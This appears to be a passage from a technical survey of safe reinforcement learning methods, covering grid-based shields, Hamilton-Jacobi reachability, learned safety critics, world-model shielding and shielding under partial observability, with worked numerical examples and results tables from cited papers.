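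Brorholt and colleagues therefore replaced height with energy and kept velocity. For each cell of the new grid, their program converts sample points to height and velocity, simulates the ball, and converts the results back to energy and velocity. They prove that a correct shield on the new grid is also correct for the original system. The new grid had 650 cells instead of 520,000, and the program finished in 1.3 seconds. They report a thousandfold gain over the earlier run, which took 19 minutes. The grid of 900,000 cells, which is closer in size to the one with 520,000, took 2 minutes 14 seconds, so a gain of about a hundredfold is more realistic. The agent did slightly better under the new shield, with an average cost of 36.6 compared with 37.6.

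A poor choice of coordinates can make the method fail. When the group tried energy and height instead of energy and velocity, the program deleted every cell, because energy and height do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. In a satellite task with several obstacles, switching to angle and distance from the centre reduced the grid only from 176,400 cells to 27,300. For the pole on the cart, the group knew of no helpful conserved quantity. They stopped the deletions after three passes on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the rough border that had emerged, and measured angular velocity relative to that curve. This cut the grid from 900 cells to 400.

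New coordinates reduce m but leave k unchanged. With equally good coordinates, a system with six variables would need 650³ cells, or about 275 million, which a computer can handle. Finding such coordinates requires a good understanding of the system, and they may not exist. Another option is to describe the border with a formula instead of cells. Zhu, Magill and colleagues did this for a pendulum in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using a polynomial that a separate program verified.

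### Compressing a finished shield

Neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so a finished shield contains a lot of repetition. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes a grid shield automatically and an algorithm that merges neighbouring cells into larger boxes when they allow the same actions. For the ball, the tool used 1,300 velocity intervals, 550 height intervals and a marker for whether the ball had stopped, which makes 1,430,000 cells. Merging reduced these to 2,972 boxes. Half of the original cells described a ball that had already stopped, so they were unsafe from the start and easy to merge.

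The smaller shield behaves exactly like the original and fits more easily on a small onboard computer. But the tool had to compute all 1,430,000 cells first, which took 218 seconds, and merging took another 53. With six variables, the tool would never finish computing the cells, so it could not start merging them. Changing coordinates reduces the number of cells to compute. With energy in place of height, the tool needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds, and merging then left 79 boxes.

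Uppaal Coshy relies on simulation and provides weaker evidence than the 2023 study. When an action's outcome is partly random, the tool samples outcomes instead of working through them systematically, so it can miss rare ones. Brorholt and colleagues saw no unsafe run in 10,000, which limits the probability of a violation to about 0.05 percent.

The user also has to decide where the grid ends. A ball that falls fast enough leaves the range of velocities the grid covers, and the tool can treat this as safe or unsafe. If the tool treats it as safe, the shield's guarantee doesn't cover what happens outside the grid. If the tool treats it as unsafe, the shield stops the agent from hitting a fast ball, even though a fast ball is in no danger of ceasing to bounce.

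### Fewer variables or uneven cells

Leaving out a variable lowers k itself, so it shrinks the grid far more than any change in cell size. Some variables can be left out without any loss. The cart with the pole has four state variables, but the cart's position and speed do not appear in the equation for how the pole tips. A shield that only has to keep the pole upright can ignore them, and Brorholt and colleagues left them out.

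If the variable does matter, leaving it out can make the shield unsafe, because Uppaal Coshy sets every omitted variable to its initial value. If someone left out the speed of a car that starts at rest, the tool would compute the shield as though the car were stationary at every decision, and the shield could allow it to drive into a wall at 20 metres per second. As a rule of thumb, Brorholt and colleagues suggest omitting a variable only if it has the same value at every decision or is used only to track performance.

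Uneven grids use small cells near the border of the safe set and large ones elsewhere. Some researchers stack several grids of different fineness, hoping that the coarse ones will be enough most of the time. The 2,972 boxes for the ball suggest how much this could save in two dimensions. In higher dimensions, the border becomes large. If a grid with 721 pieces per variable needs small cells all along a border in six dimensions, it needs on the order of 721⁵, or 2 × 10¹⁴, of them, which is 721 times fewer than a uniform grid but still far too many.

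Reduced-order models compress many variables into a few new ones. *GenSafe* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data on a flat map so that similar points end up close together. It divides the map into clusters and treats each cluster as one state. For each cluster and range of actions, it averages the safety costs observed so far. When the agent proposes an action, GenSafe looks for the closest action whose estimated cost is within the limit.

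This method works with little data and any number of variables, but it gives no guarantee. It assumes that states close together on the map are about equally dangerous. But t-SNE measures similarity between sensor readings, and two nearly identical readings can come from a car that can still stop and one that can't. A grid shield would rule out a cell that contained both, whereas this method averages their costs, so a cluster with nine harmless observations and one crash gets a tenth of the cost of a crash. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the compression loses information and that errors build up over long predictions. They therefore correct only the current action, and describe the result as a higher chance of meeting the constraints.

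### A grid for unknown dynamics

The grid shields above need a model to simulate. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) instead learn the safe set from recorded steps. They assume the system is a linear Markov decision process, in which the probability of moving into any region is a weighted sum of d features, which are known functions of the state and action. The program estimates the unknown weights by regression.

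The program then evaluates safety on a lattice of regularly spaced points, treating every other state like its nearest lattice point. To stay on the safe side, it makes two deductions from the estimated probability of remaining safe. One allows for having limited data. The other allows for the distance to the lattice point and equals

d × L × δ

where L limits how fast any feature can change with the state and δ is the lattice spacing. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, every state that passes this test can stay safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

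They tested the method on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The task has two state variables, which they covered with a lattice of 200 × 30 = 6,000 points. They trained a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. All 30 training runs were free of unsafe steps with the shield, compared with 9 of 30 without it. The shielded agent also reached the goal in more runs (28 compared with 23). With the shield, a second learning algorithm became equally safe but reached the goal in 20 runs instead of 23, possibly because the shield blocked some of the fast swings needed to get up the hill.

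The theorem does not explain these results. The experiment used 108 features, some of which change quickly with the state. If they are scaled as the theorem requires, the deduction for the lattice is more than 5, and no state would pass because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The experiment used a hand-tuned confidence setting, and Hashimoto and colleagues describe the repeated updating of the shield as a practical procedure motivated by the theory. They concede that the lattice suffers from the usual explosion in the number of states, and they restrict the method to low-dimensional systems. For larger systems, they suggest using uneven cells and splitting a system into parts that can be checked separately.

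### A shield for hypersonic flight

A grid over four state variables has to use large cells. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies a grid shield to a simulated aircraft flying at several times the speed of sound. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass, and the agent chooses among 20 combinations of angle of attack and throttle. The aircraft must stay within limits on air pressure, heating, load and Mach number, and exceeding any of them counts as physical failure.

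The grid has about 10,000 cells, or an average of ten pieces per variable. As in the ball example, a program repeatedly deletes cells with no safe action until every remaining cell has one. The agent then learns a Q-table for the remaining cells. In Rastgoftar's simulation, the aircraft starts with its flight-path angle outside the desired range, returns to level flight and breaks none of the limits.

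Rastgoftar writes that the shield guarantees the aircraft will stay in the safe region, but the proof covers only the simplified system of cells. The program checks each action from one representative state per cell, so an aircraft near the edge of a cell may end up somewhere other than predicted, possibly in a deleted cell. For the ball, checking four points in each much smaller cell was not enough to prevent an unsafe run. The training procedure also resets episodes in which the aircraft breaks a hard limit, a step that would be unnecessary if the guarantee covered the real trajectory.

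### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering, uses a grid more precisely by storing a number at each point instead of a safe or unsafe label. The number is typically the closest the system would ever come to an obstacle under the best possible control and the worst disturbances, such as wind. A positive value means that the controller can avoid a collision. A program computes the values by solving a differential equation backwards in time, and the controller interpolates between grid points. Because the values vary smoothly over most of the space, the grid can be coarser than one that only separates safe from unsafe.

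The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 points per variable, a grid has about 10,000 points in two dimensions, over 10⁸ in four and over 10¹² in six. Storing one value per point in six dimensions takes several terabytes. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), this growth usually limits the method to five or six state variables. The solution is also valid only for the obstacles used in the calculation, so a robot that sees a new obstacle needs a new solution.

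Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, computed Hamilton-Jacobi values for simulated racing cars on a powerful workstation. A simple car model with three state variables took over 38 hours. A more realistic model with six required a coarser grid and still took over 115 hours. The resulting 2.4-gigabyte file has room for about 600 million four-byte numbers, or 29 points per variable. Interpolating between points this far apart was too inaccurate, and the car crashed before finishing three laps.

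Gould and colleagues' own method doesn't use a grid. At each moment, it samples possible control sequences and, for each, computes a range that is certain to contain the car's path. In simulations with the six-variable model, the car crashed in 26 of 540 runs, compared with 141 when the planner ignored disturbances. In 25 of the 26, the car had started so close to the edge of the track that the planner never found a safe option. But the method predicts only a short time ahead, 0.6 seconds in the tests on a physical model car, so it can steer the car into a state from which a later crash is unavoidable, which a control-invariant set rules out.

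Faster hardware helps more with new obstacles than with additional variables. The solver in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) runs on a graphics processor as part of a robot's control loop, fast enough to update the values as the robot moves. But at 101 points per variable, each additional variable makes the grid 101 times larger.

Beyond about six state variables, researchers give up the grid and can no longer check their answers against a grid solution. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) approximates the values with a neural network and includes a test on a drone with ten state variables. Exact grid values were infeasible to compute for the drone, so the comparison left out every method that depends on them. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) estimates the values by random sampling in a pursuit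 game with 45 state variables, using about 7 megabytes of memory per iteration. A grid with 101 points per variable would need about 10⁹⁰ cells, so there is no grid solution to compare the estimates with.

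## Replacing the table with a learned safety critic

A grid stores a value for every cell, so it stops working at about six state variables. A neural network stores only its parameters and computes a danger estimate from a given state and action. It can do this for states the agent has never visited, because similar inputs usually produce similar outputs. But an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. The convergence proofs for tables assume that the agent can correct each entry without changing the rest, so they do not apply to networks.

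### Learning from recorded steps

The agent saves each step as a transition, which consists of the state s, the action a, the next state s′ and a label for whether s was unsafe. The network then trains on random batches of these transitions. Each transition needs a target, which is the number the network should output for it.

The target for a discounted violation probability comes from the safety critic's Bellman equation, with the factor γ in front of the sum. The program cannot compute that sum without the transition probabilities, so it uses the one next state it recorded and the network's own estimate Q̂:

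y = 1, if s is unsafe

y = γ Q̂(s′, a′), otherwise

where a′ is the policy's action in s′. Training reduces the squared difference between Q̂(s, a) and y. Suppose the network gives 0.02 for the current action and 0.30 for the next one. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.297, so training raises the first estimate. Each such update carries information about a crash back by only one step.

### Learning the worst margin

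A crash label is the same for a near miss as for a comfortable pass. A network can instead learn the Hamilton-Jacobi value V(s), the smallest margin along the trajectory under the best possible control, where the margin h(s) is negative in unsafe states. That smallest margin is either the current one or the smallest one from the next state onwards, which gives the Bellman equation in *CrossSafe* (2026) for systems without randomness:

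V(s) = min{h(s), max_a V(s′)}

An action is safe if the value of the state it leads to is at least 0.

This equation has too many solutions to be a training target. If the margin is 5 in every state, the correct value is 5, but a network that outputs −1 everywhere also satisfies the equation, because min{5, −1} = −1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe the usual remedy, which Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

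V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), max_a V(s′)}

It treats the episode as ending at each step with probability 1 − γ. If the episode ends, its score is the current margin. In the example, 5 is now the only solution.

The discount makes states look safer than they are. Suppose a robot is certain to fail in n steps, with a margin of 10 until then and −2 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, its discounted value is 10 − 12 × 0.99ⁿ. This becomes positive at n = 19, so the critic would label the robot safe when it is 19 steps from certain failure. Raising γ towards 1 during training shrinks the error. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that preserves the boundary between safe states and states where failure is unavoidable.

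### SQRL and Recovery RL

SQRL, the algorithm in *Learning to be Safe*, trains in two phases. The agent first practises an easier task where failures are acceptable, then learns a harder one while the critic filters its actions. Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a safety critic, and with four earlier methods for limiting risk. In the lava-pit task, set on a two-dimensional map, the SQRL agent fell in about 1 percent of the time. Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot, practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. With SQRL it fell about 5 percent of the time, roughly a third as often as with SAC. In the third task, where a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom turned a cube, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but SAC turned it more successfully.

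Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase meets the risk threshold under four assumptions, which they do not claim hold in their experiments. The critic must be exactly right for every state and action encountered in training, and the first phase must cover everything the agent encounters in the second. Any action that can lead directly to an unsafe state must do so with a probability above ε, which excludes small risks. Every state that is not yet unsafe must also have an action that can lead to another state that is not unsafe. This last assumption fails for a car that can no longer stop before a wall, because the car eventually reaches a state where every action leads to a crash.

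*Recovery RL* gives the critic examples of danger before the agent starts. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent in various locations and steered it into the nearest obstacle. They tested the method on six simulated tasks. Three used only a position on a two-dimensional map, one used images of a maze, and two required a robot to pull out a block without toppling others. *Recovery RL* achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best of the earlier safe methods, which included SQRL. The other methods often completed about as many tasks but with many more violations. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, *Recovery RL* achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method, over three runs per method.

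In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger, but either too late or without a recovery policy good enough to escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy, one that learns to choose the action with the lowest estimated danger and one that plans ahead with a learned model of the environment. The first did much worse at pulling out blocks, and they suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

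### A safety filter from ordinary Q-learning

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) obtains a safety critic by changing only the reward, so any standard Q-learning program can train it. Each safe step gives a reward between 0 and 1, which increases with distance from danger. Entering an unsafe state at time t gives a penalty of 1/(γ^t(1 − γ)).

The penalty grows with time because discounting would shrink a fixed one. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that lies 200 steps ahead counts for 13, while the rewards before it can add up to 87, so a doomed state could have a positive value. The growing penalty cancels the discount, so states from which the agent can stay safe have positive values, doomed states have negative ones, and 0 is the correct threshold. Sue and colleagues limit episode length because the penalty would reach 2.3 million at t = 1,000.

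The filter provably keeps the agent safe if the Q-function is exact. In a test with two state variables, position and velocity, the learned safe set at threshold 0 lay entirely inside the true one. A simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle needed a threshold of 67.38, which was found by trying different values. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes each.

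| Method | Return | Episodes without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety mechanism | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | −2.1 | 100% |
| Automatically adjusted penalty | 2.8 | 100% |
| Safety filter | 7.1 | 100% |

Sue and colleagues also tested a soft silicone limb whose four state variables were two bending angles and their rates of change. The limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical, but they trained the filter in a simulator whose predictions were off by about 15 degrees. The real limb stayed within the limit only after they raised the threshold to 90. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when the critic is imperfect. The threshold also no longer represents a probability, so a designer cannot derive it from an acceptable level of risk.

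### Predicting falls on a humanoid

Chen and colleagues applied the worst-margin value to a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, far too many for a grid. Their critic predicts whether a given walking policy will fall or collide, and does not choose actions. They compared a critic trained on the usual one-step target with one trained on a multi-step target, which takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, often dozens. They also trained a third network directly on the final outcome of each recording. The table shows how often each one labelled a state safe when a violation followed.

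| Test | One-step target | Multi-step target | Recorded outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Real robot, pushes | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

The one-step critic failed because information about a fall took too many updates to reach the states that preceded it. The multi-step target fixed most of this problem in simulation. On the real robot, even the network that learned from recorded outcomes missed a fifth of the dangerous states. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from differences between the simulator and the real robot, and a better target would not remove it.

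*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst margin to choose actions. The agent learns a safety value for its own policy and uses it as a ceiling on the task value, so a high reward cannot make up for a low margin. The paper reports near-zero violations in simulated control tasks where an adversary disturbs the agent. The designer has to scale margins to match rewards, which brings back some of the difficulty of choosing a penalty. The convergence proof covers finite sets of states and actions, but the experiments use neural networks.

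### Small residuals and large errors

The Bellman residual is the gap between Q̂(s, a) and the value that the Bellman equation gives when Q̂ supplies the values of the next state. Let δ be the largest residual over all states and actions, which mathematicians call its sup-norm, and let e be the largest error in Q̂. The equation multiplies any error in the next state's value by at most γ. The error therefore satisfies e ≤ δ + γe, which rearranges to

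e ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the error can be as large as 0.1, or twice a risk threshold of 0.05.

Errors of almost this size can occur in a very simple case. Suppose a robot has a 0.1 percent chance of crashing at every step, whatever it does. A critic that outputs 0 for every state before the crash has a residual of just under 0.001, but the correct discounted value is about 0.09. With this critic, the shield would approve every action, even though the robot has a 63 percent chance of crashing within 1,000 steps.

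A designer could subtract the possible error from the threshold, but 0.05 − 0.1 is negative, so the shield would block everything. For the adjusted threshold to be positive, the residual must be below 0.0005. A discount factor closer to 1 captures distant dangers better but requires a smaller residual, below 0.00005 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, the formula gives no bound.

Training reduces an average error and does not measure the largest residual. A root-mean-square residual of 0.001 can be consistent with a residual of 0.1 on one transition in 10,000. Randomness also hides the residual. If an action leads to an immediate crash 5 percent of the time, the recorded targets are mostly 0 and occasionally 1. Even a perfect estimate of 0.05 has an average squared error of 0.0475, so a high loss does not necessarily mean the critic is bad.

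### Choosing among noisy estimates

Selecting the action with the lowest estimated danger favours actions whose danger the critic has underestimated. Suppose ten actions each carry a true risk of 0.10, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.04. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.04. There is a 67 percent chance that at least one estimate falls below a safety threshold of 0.05, although none should. This chance rises with the number of actions.

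If the training target also uses the lowest estimate, the error spreads to earlier states. Srinivasan and colleagues partly avoid this by using the policy's own action in the target. The critic in *Recovery RL* is more prone to the error because its targets include the actions of a recovery policy trained to minimize the risk estimates. Worst-margin methods have the same problem, except that they take the maximum over estimates of safety.

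### Too few examples near the boundary

A good shield prevents most of the violations the critic would learn from. If 1,000 attempts at a risky manoeuvre produce ten crashes, another 1,000 could easily produce five or fifteen, so the estimated risk remains rough. Crashes reveal when the critic has underestimated an action's danger, but an action whose danger it overestimates stays blocked, as under a robust shield, so the agent gathers no experience of it that could correct the estimate.

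Srinivasan and colleagues respond by choosing practice actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. They keep the critic fixed in the second phase, which prevents it from forgetting what it has learned about danger but also from correcting its mistakes. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists such forgetting as an obstacle to guaranteeing safety with limited samples. In *Recovery RL*, leaving out the violations collected in advance hurt performance much more than switching off later updates. A thousand recorded transitions were enough for the block task, and performance fell sharply with fewer.

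### Ensembles, calibration and verification

A pessimistic ensemble trains several critics and uses the highest danger estimate. In the example with ten actions, five critics with independent errors would reduce the chance that any of the dangerous actions passes from 67 percent to about 0.01 percent. But an action with a true risk of 0.03 would pass only 16 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent under a single critic. Critics that learn from the same data also tend to make the same errors, and if all five do, the ensemble is no safer than one critic.

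Another option is to tune the threshold until violations stop, as Sue and colleagues did. Their filter had no violations in 1,000 test episodes with the car. If they had fixed the threshold before those episodes, the result would give 95 percent confidence that the average violation probability is below about 0.3 percent. As with the tests of grid shields, this figure applies only to the policy tested. When they paired the filter with a policy trained with a different learning algorithm, PPO, 1.2 percent of episodes had a violation.

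Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold from fresh examples. Suppose a designer ranks 99 known dangerous actions by the critic's danger score. If the shield blocks everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest, a new dangerous action has at most a 5 percent chance of getting through. This limit holds even if the critic is poor, although the shield will then block many safe actions too. The new action must come from the same distribution as the 99, which fails when the new threshold changes where the agent goes or when a robot moves from simulation to the real world. The 5 percent is also an average over all dangerous actions, so the shield may miss every action of one rare kind.

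A verification program tries to prove that the network satisfies a safety condition at every state in a region, often by dividing the region into boxes and bounding the network's output in each. Chen and colleagues note that learned barrier functions, a related kind of safety function, need this step because training enforces the condition only at sampled states. A successful proof rules out errors between the samples, but it depends on a correct model of how the system moves. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of cells in a grid does.

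### Simulating the risk in a learned world model

Goodall and Belardinelli extended *RECREG* to images using DreamerV3, a learning algorithm by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. DreamerV3 trains a world model, a neural network that compresses what the agent has seen into an internal state and predicts how it will change. Goodall and Belardinelli added an output that predicts violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the program simulates 512 futures that begin with this action and follow the backup policy for 30 or 50 steps. If more than 1 percent of these futures contain a violation, the backup policy acts instead. Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), an earlier method by the same researchers, also checks actions by simulating futures in a world model.

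They tested both methods on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The agent sees images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The first rule requires the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. The second requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The table gives averages over five training runs, with violations per 10,000 steps.

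| Method | Rule 1: return | Rule 1: violations | Rule 2: return | Rule 2: violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3, no safety mechanism | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3, adjustable penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| *RECREG* | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |
| PPO with a cost budget | 506 | 25.6 | 80 | 16.8 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 543 | 23.9 | 342 | 22.0 |

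*RECREG* had the highest return under both rules, though its lead over AMBS under the second is within the margin of error. It reduced violations by 86 percent under the second rule but only 16 percent under the first. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the smaller reduction to the first rule's similarity to good play. The last two methods do not use a world model, so their low scores may be weak evidence of the value of shielding.

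The trade-off between safety and return was clearer in Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks. Compared with unprotected DreamerV3, *RECREG* cut violations by 89 to 96 percent in three tasks, but its return was 22 percent lower in one and about 60 percent lower in the other two. AMBS performed similarly. In the easiest task, *RECREG* still averaged 5 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

As in the tabular model-based mode, the guarantee requires every predicted distribution over next states to be within ε′/H of the true one. With the experiment's settings of ε′ = 0.01 and H = 30, the distance must be at most 0.00033. The proof uses total variation distance, which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever two distributions do not overlap. If a car is certain to stop at one point and the model predicts with certainty that it will stop a millimetre away, the distance is 1. A model could therefore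 be accurate enough for driving and still fail this condition.

The experiments also apply the risk limit differently from the theorem. The step limit and ε′ are both 0.01, so once the shield has allowed for model error, it should approve an action only if no simulated future contains a violation. Instead, it approves actions with violations in up to 5 of 512 simulated futures. An action with a 2 percent risk within the model passes this check about 6 percent of the time. Over the 27,000 steps of a Seaquest episode, the step limits add up to 270, far more than any permissible total. Keeping the total at 0.05 would require a limit of about 0.000002 per step. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that a single action meets that limit would take more than a million simulations without a violation.

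Running more simulations also cannot correct a wrong starting state. A single Seaquest image does not show how long ago the submarine picked up a diver, so the world model has to keep that information in its internal state. If the information is lost, all 512 simulations start from the same wrong state, and their agreement is not evidence that the action is safe.

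## When the agent cannot see the full state

The submarine's forgotten diver is an example of partial observability, where the agent's observations do not fully determine the state. A danger estimate based on such an observation can be wrong no matter how much data the agent collects.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building where corridors A and B look identical to its camera. Turning left leads to a lift in A and down a staircase in B, so the correct danger of turning left is 0 in A and 1 in B. A critic that receives only the camera image must give turning left the same danger estimate in both corridors. If 3 of the robot's 100 training visits were to B and the rest were to A, the estimate is 0.03, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows the robot to turn left in both corridors. If 10 of the visits were to B, the estimate is 0.10, and the shield blocks the turn even in A. More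 training data would only give a more precise estimate of how often the robot visits each corridor.

The estimate of 0.03 would be reasonable if the robot kept meeting the corridors in the same proportions and had only the current image. But the proportions change as the policy changes, and a robot moved to a floor with mostly B corridors would keep turning left. The robot may also have seen more than the current image. If it has just passed a red door, and only B has one, the danger is 1.

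*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure in a small grid with hidden traps. The agent could not observe exactly where it had started or how far each move took it. A deep Q-network valued moving south at 784, more than any other move, when the agent could have been in any of several columns, but at −456 when only the second column was possible. The agent moved south twice and hit a trap.

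### Beliefs and belief supports

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process with a set of observations and a probability O(z | s) of observing z in state s. The agent sees z but not s. Its belief b gives the probability of each state, given everything it has observed and done. After action a and observation z, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

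where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

The belief support is the set of states that the agent's belief gives a probability above zero. In the corridor example, the belief might be 0.97 for A and 0.03 for B, so the support is {A, B}. Seeing the red door reduces it to {B}. The agent can update the support without knowing any probabilities. It keeps every state that the last action could have reached from some state in the previous support and that could have produced the new observation.

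### One plan for every possible state

A strict shield permits an action only if a single continuation is safe from every state in the support, because the agent cannot tell which of those states it is in. Suppose turning right is fatal in corridor A and turning left is fatal in corridor B. Each corridor has a safe turn, but no turn is safe in both. The shield therefore has to keep the robot from having to turn before it knows which corridor it is in, perhaps by making it check for the red door first.

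A program can find the safe supports the same way it finds the safe cells of a grid, by repeated deletion. It first deletes every support that contains an unsafe state. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, require the agent to stay safe and also reach a goal with probability 1. Their "winning region" is the set of supports from which it can do both.

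Under this standard, a state with a probability of one in a million counts as much as one with a probability of 90 percent, so it doesn't matter how often the agent visited each state in training. But the shield can only enforce a risk of zero, not a threshold such as 5 percent.

The agent also needs memory, because it may have to act differently in places that look the same. Junges and colleagues describe a maze in which three corridors that look alike lead down from a passage at the top, with the goal at the bottom of the middle one. An agent in an outer corridor must go up, along the passage and then down the middle corridor.

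A set of n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, which is 1,048,575 for n = 20. Sensors reduce this number because every state in a support must fit the latest observation. If the 20 states divide evenly among four observations, only 4 × (2⁵ − 1) = 124 supports remain. The number depends more on how many states share an observation than on how many states there are. Among Junges and colleagues' tasks, one with 37 states and four observations has 1.1 billion supports, while another with 4,232 states and 2,202 observations has only 110 million.

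### What a program can decide

Almost-sure safety means avoiding unsafe states with probability 1. With full observation, an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether some policy achieves this. Under partial observability, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, according to *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009). An algorithm can solve it in exponential time, but none can solve every case in polynomial time. The policy may also need memory exponential in the number of states. Deciding whether an agent can stay safe with any probability above zero is equally hard.

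The quantitative safety problem is to decide whether some policy can stay safe forever with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen ε such as 0.05. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every POMDP. Even approximating the best achievable probability of reaching a goal is undecidable. Both results assume an unlimited number of steps. If the number is fixed, a program could in principle work through every possible history.

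The problem remains hard even when the agent has no sensors. *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (2011) covers machines that follow a sequence of actions without observing anything. For these machines, almost-sure safety is PSPACE-complete, so a program can decide it with polynomial memory, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. With more complicated rules, such as "from some point on, never leave the base", even the almost-sure problem is undecidable. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) proved in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* that it becomes decidable again, and EXPTIME-complete, if the policy may use only finite memory.

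Particular tasks can still be solvable even though the worst case is exponential. When Junges and colleagues ran a standard verification tool on the full set of supports, it finished only 3 of 12 test cases within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. Their method uses a logic solver to find simple policies that lead safely to the goal, adds the supports where those policies work to the target region, and then looks for policies that lead to the enlarged region. It finished all 12 cases, including one with 816 states and 7.7 × 10²⁵ supports, which took under 13 minutes. The method may miss some winning supports, but this only makes the shield more cautious.

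### Shielding a learning agent

Carr and colleagues used these shields to train deep reinforcement learning agents on six grid tasks with 37 to 5,976 states. Computing each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. During training, a program tracked the belief support and masked every action that could lead out of the winning region.

The designer must know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. If the agent only has to avoid unsafe states, listing extra transitions just makes the shield more cautious, but omitting one can let the agent enter an unsafe state. For example, if a robot sometimes slides two squares and the model allows for only one, the shield may let it stop next to a trap. If the agent must also reach a goal, the list has to be exact, because the only apparent route to the goal could depend on a transition that does not exist.

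The table shows violations for agents trained with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, over 5,000 episodes. The figures are averages over the six tasks, and each episode can have at most one violation. For the last two rows, Carr and colleagues began removing the shield after 1,000 episodes.

| Setup | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
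| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the support as an extra input helped it learn but did not make it safe. In the trap task, Carr and colleagues even gave an unshielded agent the list of actions the shield would have allowed, and it still did much worse than a shielded agent that saw only the raw observations.

Requiring zero risk sometimes lowered the reward. In a task with a rover that must not run out of fuel, the unshielded agent did better when episodes were very short, because it risked heading for the goal without recharging. In a task where the agent flees a faster robot, the shield hardly changed the reward. Most of the moves it blocked had only a very small chance of causing a collision, and the agent could scan the grid instead, which reduced the number of states it had to consider.

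### Building the shield in pieces

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide a large model into smaller ones. Each submodel contains some of the states plus any that the agent could enter from them in one step. A program computes a shield for each submodel, and the agent may take an action only if all of these shields allow it. Dividing the model reduces the number of supports, which are the sets of states the agent might be in. Forty states that look alike have about 1.1 × 10¹² supports, while four groups of ten have 4,092 in total, not counting the extra states at the borders.

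The table compares a single shield with the divided version. The program gave up after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Task | States in full model | Time, single shield | States in submodel | Time, divided shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle (8) | 65 | 18 s | 37 | 5 s |
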